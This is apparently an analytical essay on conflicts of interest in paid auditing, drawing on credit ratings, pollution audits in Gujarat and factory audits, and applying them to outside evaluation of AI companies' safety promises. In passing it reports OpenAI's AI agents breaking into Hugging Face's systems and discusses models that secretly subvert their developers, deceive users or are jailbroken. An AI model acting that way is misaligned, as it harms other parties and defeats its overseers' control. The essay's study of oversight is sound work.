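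There is some evidence of the same behaviour in accounting. Cowle and Rowe found that clients leaving an audit office with many adverse opinions were more likely to move to one with few. Eric Lohwasser found that companies whose earnings fall just short of analysts' forecasts are also more likely to fire their auditors, according to Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023). In such cases, the auditor may have stopped the company from inflating its earnings to meet the forecast.

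Over time, shopping gives auditors a reason to become more lenient before anyone asks. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish this leniency from shopping itself. If rating agencies made only honest errors and issuers picked the most favourable ratings, a second rating should have been reassuring, because two agencies would have had to err in the issuer's favour. But AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. This is hard to explain by shopping alone and suggests that the agencies had become more lenient. Similarly, an AI company could disclose every evaluator it approached, and readers would still be misled if all of them had already become more lenient.

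### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The model treats a false pass as a deliberate choice. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that the real problem is unconscious bias. Bookkeeping involves a lot of judgement and auditors work closely with their clients, so even an honest, meticulous auditor can come to see a doubtful item the client's way. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*.

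If they are right, raising L may achieve little, because a penalty for false passes deters an auditor who knows that the pass is false but not one who sincerely believes that the safeguard works.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm for this kind of bias, though nine later withdrew their answers. They gave the auditors five problems that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. In one, a company pays $200 million for a football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million, and records the whole $212 million difference as an asset called goodwill. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company. All of them then decided whether to accept the company's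 accounting and gave the figures they thought were right.

Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The auditors' own figures differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effect of the role is surprising because nobody had a real client or fee at stake, and the participants had good reason to be on guard. They had all recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

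However, the experiment had no neutral group, so part of the gap could come from auditors being too harsh on behalf of the investor. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that credit ratings can lean towards the investor's position when investors pay.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people can put such a bias aside when they have a reason to. They recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same material about a company for sale. The advisers gave public advice, then wrote down a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors.

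The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers valued it at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers knew that they might be biased, but they thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million. Their estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a payment tied to the sale price, and some the chance of future business from the person they advised. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates, and even advisers on a fixed fee gave estimates that favoured their own side. This suggests that banning payment by result won't make an auditor neutral. But the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay.

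Moore and colleagues concede that nobody in their experiments faced punishment for fraud. They doubt that punishment would cancel the bias, because the client's wishes are immediate and vivid while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. That seems right for the individual auditor, but less so for the firm. A firm with a lot to lose can have a partner who has never met the client review the file, or make its staff write down what would count as a failure before they see the results. Such rules can reduce a bias that no individual has noticed, so penalties can help by giving firms a reason to adopt them, as long as exposure is likely enough.

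Disclosing a conflict of interest may do less to correct for it than readers expect. According to James R. Martin's summary of their article, Bazerman and colleagues warned that readers who learn of a conflict can't work out how much to discount the report, and that auditors may become more biased after disclosing one. METR's candid statements about its ties to AI companies are useful to readers, but on this view they don't make its judgement more neutral.

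### What happened when borrowers paid for ratings

Credit ratings provide evidence from outside the laboratory, with real money at stake. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and borrowers with better grades pay less interest. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, or issuers, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise, about a fifth of a rating category, lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved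 it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

This is good evidence that who pays affects the ratings, because any general change in the quality of bonds would have affected both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. But issuers may have given S&P more private information once they became its customers, in which case some of the increase made the ratings more accurate. The increase was also modest, at a fifth of a category.

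The distortion was far larger in the ratings of CDOs. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main agencies. They compared the share of each deal that the agency graded AAA with the share its own model would have graded AAA. Of the agency's adjustments, 84% raised the AAA share above the model's figure. The average adjustment gave AAA grades to an extra 12.1% of the deal.

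The rating agency exceeded the model's AAA share most for the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model supported AAA ratings for 42.6% of the deal on average, and the agency granted them for 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing to the share the model supported.

Griffin and Tang found that legitimate factors such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses didn't explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later. Until April 2007, most of the AAA debt met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. If the agency had followed its own model and standards, it would have rated the average AAA tranche BBB.

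Griffin and Tang had no investor-paid agency for comparison, so their study doesn't prove that fees caused the inflation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, which is what one would expect if the bias was unconscious or if people avoided writing it down. Either way, the inflation occurred between the model's result and the published grade. AI evaluators take a similar step when they turn test scores into a conclusion about a safeguard, and publishing both the scores and the conclusion would make that step easier to check.

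Credit rating agencies told their critics that they would never risk their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined that defence in a formal model and found that concern for reputation isn't always enough to deter them.

More recent evidence links rating agencies' leniency to how much a downgrade would cost the client. Some loans charge more interest when the borrower's credit rating falls, but not at every step. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a fall to A− would have cost up to about $225,000 a year. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, used these steps to show that a one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made it 26% less likely in a given quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also held within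 a single loan over time, so it can't simply reflect which companies choose such loans.

S&P and Moody's later paid large settlements to the US government over their pre-crisis ratings and renewed their commitments to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the pattern weakened afterwards. Bazerman and his co-authors would have predicted this, since a fine doesn't remove a bias that nobody notices. But the result is also consistent with the model. The settlements concerned mortgage securities, and if the chance of exposure over an ordinary company loan stayed close to zero, even a very large L would have changed little.

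### Auditors who warn their clients' investors anyway

Studies of company auditors are more encouraging. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a client will survive the next year must issue a going-concern warning, which clients dread. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined whether auditors with lucrative consulting work were less willing to issue these warnings. They found no significant association between the warnings and non-audit fees (including consulting), audit fees, or total fees.

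Reynolds and Francis found that, among 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, those most important to their local audit office were more likely to receive a warning, after adjustment for their financial condition. This is the opposite of what the critics feared, probably because a large client's collapse attracts more lawsuits and publicity. In September 2000, Francis sent the paper to the SEC as evidence on the agency's proposal to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. Enron's collapse the following year was a single case and doesn't refute a result based on thousands of companies.

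These findings and the evidence on ratings can both be true, partly because the studies make different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared an agency that investors paid with one that issuers paid. DeFond and colleagues compared auditors who earned more from a client with auditors who earned less, but the client paid them all. If working for the client creates a bias whatever the fee, as the experiment with the advisers suggests, both groups would have it and the comparison would miss it. Reynolds and Francis state that their design assumes auditors are objective towards their smaller clients.

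The chance of exposure also differs. When a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean audit report, everybody can see that the auditor gave no warning. If p is 80% in such a case, with q at 0.5 and L at $100 million as before, the auditor has a reason to stay silent only if V exceeds $160 million, which takes a profit of nearly $18 million a year from one client. Below that level, a study would find no link between fees and warnings, because the threat of exposure outweighs the fees. If p is only 5%, a profit of little more than $1 million a year is enough to tempt the auditor.

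A charter contains some promises that are easy to check and others that require judgement. If an auditor certified that Anthropic had published a Risk Report on time when it hadn't, anyone could expose the mistake in minutes, so fees would probably make no difference to the verdict. A conclusion that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a judgement, like a credit rating. Years may pass before anyone can tell whether it was right, and even then the auditor can argue that it was reasonable at the time.

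Finance researchers have to infer bias from patterns across many verdicts, because they can't measure what the right rating was at the time. But a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a factory chimney, and researchers used such repeat measurements to test auditors directly in the Indian state of Gujarat.

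## Field evidence from pollution and factory audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). 3ie, a nonprofit, later helped fund an experiment that changed how these auditors were hired and paid.

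### How plants bought their audits

Under the court's system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and capped each team at 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

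Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the experiment that the audit system produced unreliable information. The regulator mostly gave the reports a token review, and the plants went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator didn't follow up on them.

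Audit prices were also suspiciously low. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that hired their own auditors during the experiment reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a full audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. An auditor who charged the average price and took all the samples would have lost money, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Readers of an AI audit could also check whether the fee covered the work if the company published the fee and the list of tests.

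### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have these audits. Most were textile plants. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
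2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Each reading had a 20% chance of a backcheck. Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced, typically about 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places in the same way.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

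Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers didn't warn those plants' auditors or give the results to the regulator. They now had pairs of readings from the same plants, one by an auditor the plant had hired and one by somebody with no reason to please it.

### What the backchecks found

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the backchecks found that 59% did.

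About 73% of the auditors' readings also fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the backchecks would have clustered there too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who wrote down a safe number without taking a sample would have made some clean plants look dirtier by accident, whereas auditors who only wanted to flatter clients would have had no reason to do so.

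Across all pollutants, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as within the limits, compared with 55.7% in the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues treat the gap of 29 percentage points as false passes. Since about 44% of backcheck readings were over the limit, the auditors passed roughly two out of every three violations.

The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still misreported, since 39% of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and those that did may have been unusual. When the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this, they still found a large reduction of 19 points.

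Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall came from cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

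The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's use of punishment may explain this. Its records show that it threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Only the plants that expected punishment feared an honest report. The White House Accord has no penalties, so an AI company would have to fear some other consequence of an honest report, such as losing customers.

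### The same auditors under both sets of rules

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the result did not depend on the new scheme attracting honest auditors.

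The same firms gave accurate readings where they had no client to please and might face a backcheck, and flattering ones where the plant had hired them. This also rules out higher earnings and awareness of being watched by researchers as explanations, because either should have made a firm more honest everywhere. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare each firm's readings directly with the backchecks, because they had far fewer of these pairs. That estimate points the same way, but chance alone would produce one as large about 12% of the time.

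Bazerman and his co-authors argued that auditors' bias is mostly unconscious, and Duflo and colleagues present their experiment partly as a test of whether better incentives can overcome it. In Gujarat they did, but an auditor who invents a reading knows he is doing it. An AI evaluator who gives a company the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous safeguard may not realize that anything is wrong, so the experiment gives much less reason to think that new incentives would correct this leniency.

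### Which part of the package did the work

The researchers can't tell which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. They had too few plants to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail alone:

- If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would go on attracting customers, even with occasional backchecks.
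- If the regulator assigned the auditors but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, they would still lose money by taking all the samples.
- If it raised the fee without checking the work, auditors could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant.

In terms of the earlier model, the package lowered the cost of honesty and raised the chance of exposure together.

Two findings hint at the effects of separate parts of the new rules. When auditors under the new rules began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the previous year. Reported pollution showed no such jump at plants under the old rules. However, the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone under the new rules at the same time, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. The second finding is that auditors who had recently had a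 backcheck became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. A recent backcheck made no such difference at plants under the new rules, where auditors already expected checks.

Gujarat adopted only some of the reforms. The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reading the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. Officials have little chance of spotting a plausible invented number this way. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had put off the less practicable suggestions, and 3ie suspected that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors,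 might be the reason. The 80% reduction came from the full set of reforms, so the cheaper version may not achieve it.

India's national rules of 2025 depart even further from the experiment. Companies may hire their own auditors, or the authorities may assign them. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), auditors can't have other financial ties to the industries they audit, but the rules don't address conflicts that arise from how auditors are paid. The rules therefore leave in place the payment arrangement that the experiment replaced.

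### Factories audited against brands' codes

The plants in Gujarat were breaking the law rather than a private standard. A closer parallel to an AI charter is the code of conduct that a clothing, toy or electronics brand imposes on its suppliers, with promises about working hours, child labour or fire exits. The brand sends "social auditors" to check the factories. As with an AI charter, a private company writes the standard and decides how much checking to pay for.

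Factory audits aren't an exact parallel, because a brand writes a code of conduct for someone else's factory to follow, whereas an AI company usually writes its own charter and has to follow it. A brand can replace a bad supplier, so it has some reason to want the truth about one. An AI company that commissions an audit of itself has to bear the consequences of whatever the audit finds.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest social auditing companies carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted the violations in each report and compared audits of the same factory, so that permanent differences between factories wouldn't distort the results.

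The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may grow friendly with the managers, or keep looking at the problems they noticed last time. Rotating the individual auditors would address both, even if the same firm kept the contract.

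A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation, or roughly 15% more, than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That gap was larger than the one linked to who paid. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each further year added less, while graduate degrees made no detectable difference. All-female and mixed teams reported around 6% more violations than all-male ones. Unannounced audits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

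These results suggest that auditors shouldn't be judged by independence alone. An AI evaluator with no ties to a company may still miss more problems than a well-trained one paid by the company.

The study can't show how many false passes there were, because nobody repeated the audits. A shorter list of violations might mean that the auditor was lenient or that the factory had improved. Short and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier audits, which removes some of the doubt about returning auditors. The brands usually decided who paid. Interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on a factory's record, but they didn't decide at random either. The 8% is only the gap between two kinds of audit. If workers were too afraid to talk to any auditor, both lists could be badly incomplete and the gap would still be small.

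A brand may want more from an auditor than strictness. In *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020) examined when factories improve after audits. In an earlier version of that work, Short and colleagues found that suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, and improved most when both were true. So a friendly auditor may be good at helping a factory fix its problems and still be the wrong person to report them to the public. An AI company could sensibly hire one outsider to help its engineers and have another judge whether it has kept to its charter.

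### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, as Zaheer (2012) reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*. Short and colleagues call the locked exits and barred windows clear violations of that standard.

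RINA (2018) replied to its critics that the factory had complied when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire. It said photographs taken afterwards appeared to show conditions substantially different from those its auditors had seen. It also said its assessment was "no substitute for the enforcement of local regulations on workplace safety", which it considered the job first of the factory and then of the authorities. It denied that its work had contributed to the fire.

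RINA's account is possible, since a manager can lock an exit minutes after the auditor leaves. But RINA refused to release the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders can't compare it with the photographs. It was too late for a backcheck after the fire, but one done a few days after the audit might have settled whether the factory had deceived the auditors, changed afterwards or never complied at all.

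By RINA's own dates, the certificate was also about a month out of date when it was issued. The auditors visited the factory in July, about two months before the fire, and the certificate came three weeks before the fire. An AI audit goes out of date in the same way once the company changes its model or turns off a safeguard.

In 2018, survivors and labour groups complained to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about multinational companies under OECD guidelines. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, from one of the groups that complained, describes months of mediation over an agreement that would have paid the families and required RINA to improve its audits. RINA refused to sign it, but said that the body that accredits SA8000 auditors had significantly revised the standard, particularly on fire safety.

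The disaster shows that a secret report helps little when an auditor and its critics disagree about what was there on the day of the audit. A single disaster can't show how often certificates are wrong, or that dependence on a client caused this one.

### Which AI promises can be measured again

A backcheck requires a second person to measure the same thing in the same way against the same limit. Some AI promises are even better suited to backchecks than limits on chimney smoke are. Smoke changes from hour to hour, so two honest inspectors can get different readings, whereas a developer can store an exact version of its model for two evaluators to test. The model's answers will still vary somewhat at random, but both evaluators can reduce the uncertainty in their results by running more tests.

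If the model is already on sale, the second evaluator can test it through an ordinary account without telling the developer. Plants in Gujarat knew each audit date in advance and could turn on their filters for the day. A secret test avoids that problem, as long as the evaluator can confirm that the developer hasn't replaced the model since the first test.

The table compares several promises, two of them invented for illustration.

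| Promise | What a second party could do | Resemblance to a pollution reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every 3–6 months | Look up the dates | Very close, and cheaper to check |
| A released model never explains how to make a nerve agent (invented) | Put new requests to the same version | Close, though rare failures take many tests to find |
| Anthropic's internal red-teaming outperforms its bounty hunters | Rerun both sets of attacks on the same safeguards | Close if the company has kept that version and the logs |
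| Only named staff can copy a model (invented) | Inspect the controls and access records | Partial: like a fire exit, access can change between visits |
| OpenAI "sufficiently" minimises the risk of severe harm | Read the same evidence and form another opinion | Weak: no agreed limit exists |
| Anthropic delays development if it is clearly ahead and can't show that the risk is contained | Review what it knew about its rivals | Very weak: the facts are scarce and mostly outside the company |

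For the last two promises, a second auditor can only provide a second opinion, so if the two auditors disagree, no measurement can show who was wrong. A pattern across many disagreements would still be informative. If a company's auditor and an independent reviewer were both unbiased and disagreed about three safeguards, there would be a one in four chance that the same one was more lenient every time. With ten disagreements, the chance would be about one in 500. But only six companies signed the Accord, so it could take years to collect ten comparable disagreements, and the models and auditors would have changed by then.

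The small number of companies also makes occasional backchecks a weaker threat. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year. If it invented readings at all 15, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the team would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding every backcheck. At the same rate, an AI auditor with one client and one false pass would have an 80% chance of avoiding a backcheck.

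For measurable promises, a better design is to recheck a random sample of the results in each audit. If an auditor reports 500 test results, a second evaluator could rerun a random 100 of them for every company, every year. An auditor who had made up 15 of the results would have only about a 3.5% chance that none of them was in the sample. This wouldn't catch an auditor who ran every test honestly but chose easy ones, so the second evaluator should add some tests of its own.

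The clustering in Gujarat suggests another check that needs no second visit. If companies published scores instead of just passes, readers could see whether results kept landing just inside the limit. But a developer that strengthened its safeguards only until they passed would honestly produce the same pattern. Rerunning a sample of the tests would distinguish accurate scores from false ones.

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges had the regulator's backing and could visit a plant without warning. Nobody can inspect an unreleased AI model that way, because the developer decides who may test it, for how long and with which records. A second evaluator would need the developer's consent too.

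## What AI companies' contracts let outside evaluators see and publish

An AI company's contract with an evaluator determines which models the evaluator tests, for how long, with which records, and what it may publish. Most of these terms have a legitimate purpose, because companies have trade secrets and an unreleased model could do harm if it leaked. But the same terms can keep a breach of the charter out of a report even when the evaluator is honest and nobody has pressured it or changed its conclusion.

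### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside evaluators at the time. OpenAI offered to pay every evaluator or cover the cost of using its models, and some declined. It promised never to make payment depend on the results.

OpenAI kept far more control over publication. Evaluators could publish their research only after OpenAI reviewed it and approved it in writing. The company said it was checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, published reports after such a review. But a company whose approval is required can delay a report or bargain over its wording without refusing to approve it.

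The contract excerpts that OpenAI released define confidential information broadly. It includes anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology, the evaluator's own work, the terms of the agreement, and whatever the evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model. If an evaluator finds that a new model deceives its users, and OpenAI responds by keeping the model for its own engineers, the finding stays confidential even though the company may be using the model every day. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would be obsolete by then.

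The terms are confidential too, so readers may not learn what an evaluator agreed to unless OpenAI allows it. The excerpts contain no termination clause, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI could end a test halfway through.

OpenAI was still approving reports the following summer. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but there is less reason to require approval from communications staff, whose job is to look after the company's image. Readers learned of the arrangement from METR's disclosure but couldn't tell whether anyone had asked for changes.

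### How little an evaluator can learn in four days

Evaluators who follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions, report the conditions they worked under, so readers can see where these fell short. In every assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1, so it reported that it had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 suggests that 20 or more are often necessary.

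Suppose an evaluator can prepare, run and grade 75 independent tests a day. In four days it can run 300, and if it finds no breach, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is 1%. In 20 days it can run 1,500, and finding no breach would lower the bound to 0.2%. If the true breach rate were one in 200 conversations, the chance of finding no breach would be 22% over four days but less than one in 1,000 over 20 days.

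Evaluators can check some promises with simple tests, and computers can run thousands of these in an afternoon. Evaluators need more days of access when experts have to write the questions and judge the answers. They also need time to follow up strange results, which may be the most valuable thing they find.

A short test makes a reassuring result less informative, but not an alarming one. If SecureBio had found a serious failure on the second day, it would have been as real as one found on the nineteenth. A company that expects bad news therefore has a reason to keep the test short. Disclosure under AEF-1 lets readers know to discount a clean result, but the evaluator still doesn't get the missing 16 days.

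Evaluators who don't depend on fees face the same limit. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5 after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards. OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking-related jailbreak it had verified. That may well be true, but the institute couldn't confirm it.

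Too little time can also lower the quality of the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

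### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much better access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days later. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards with "access comparable to an employee's". They would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to do an auditor's job by verifying that it is keeping its safety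 commitments.

This is much better access than six days with a large volume of files. It might let an evaluator notice that managers had overruled a safety team, which testing the finished model would not reveal. But Anthropic also wrote that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that many details were still open. Without a settled right to publish, even an evaluator with full access is useful mostly to the company.

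Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. These figures don't show how much of Anthropic's money will reach Accenture as fees. Accenture's own investment could make its judgement stricter, because the firm has more to lose from a scandal, or more lenient, because it can earn the money back only if AI companies keep hiring it.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company as writing that, in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed this in June, ANI reported. So Anthropic and its critics seem to agree that developers shouldn't keep paying their own evaluators in the long term, but disagree about whether they may do so for now.

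Accenture's wider business with Anthropic may give it more reason than the fee to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and described itself as one of Accenture's "select strategic partners". Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Since the evaluation deal isn't exclusive, Accenture could also evaluate OpenAI, with the same conflict of interest.

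### Testing the arrangement against the open letter

The open letter on embedded evaluators, signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others, came out the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. The table compares the deal with the letter's conditions.

| Condition in the letter | Accenture's position at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator | Met: Accenture is a separate public company |
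| The evaluator has no other significant business with them | Apparently not met: it has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI |
| No payment or other reward depends on the findings | Doubtful: there is no sign of a fee tied to results, but Accenture earns more when businesses adopt Claude |
| Funding would survive an unwelcome result | Not shown: for now the money comes directly from Anthropic |
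| The evaluator has protection from retaliatory lawsuits | Not shown: Anthropic announced the deal with many details unsettled |

Training 30,000 people suggests that this line of business is "significant", even for a firm as large as Accenture with many other clients. The people who run that business also have a strong interest in what their colleagues at Faculty report, even if those reports matter little to the rest of Accenture.

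The third condition is the hardest to judge, because the letter rules out both payment and any "other reward" that depends on the findings, and such a reward can exist without being written into a contract. If Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards didn't work, some businesses would probably postpone buying it, and Accenture would lose the consulting work that goes with it. Accenture could reduce the loss by moving some of those customers to OpenAI's models, but not if the report put customers off AI altogether.

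The letter doesn't forbid the audited company from paying its evaluator. A firm that did no other work for AI companies could accept a fixed fee from Anthropic and still meet the first three conditions. This is probably a sensible concession when there is no common fund to pay evaluators. But the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment gave estimates that favoured their own side even when they were paid a fixed fee, so an evaluator that met every condition in the letter might still favour its client.

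### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. The tasks and limits differ a good deal between agreements.

| Evaluator | Task | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
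| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | May publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

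Apollo has the largest team whose details are public, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that tough tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough for someone to find them false, unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

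METR can set its own priorities within the training run. A company could offer an evaluator a run it already knew to be free of misbehaviour, but OpenAI chose its largest run to date, a fixed criterion that makes such cherry-picking harder. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and a study of one run can't show how common such incidents are.

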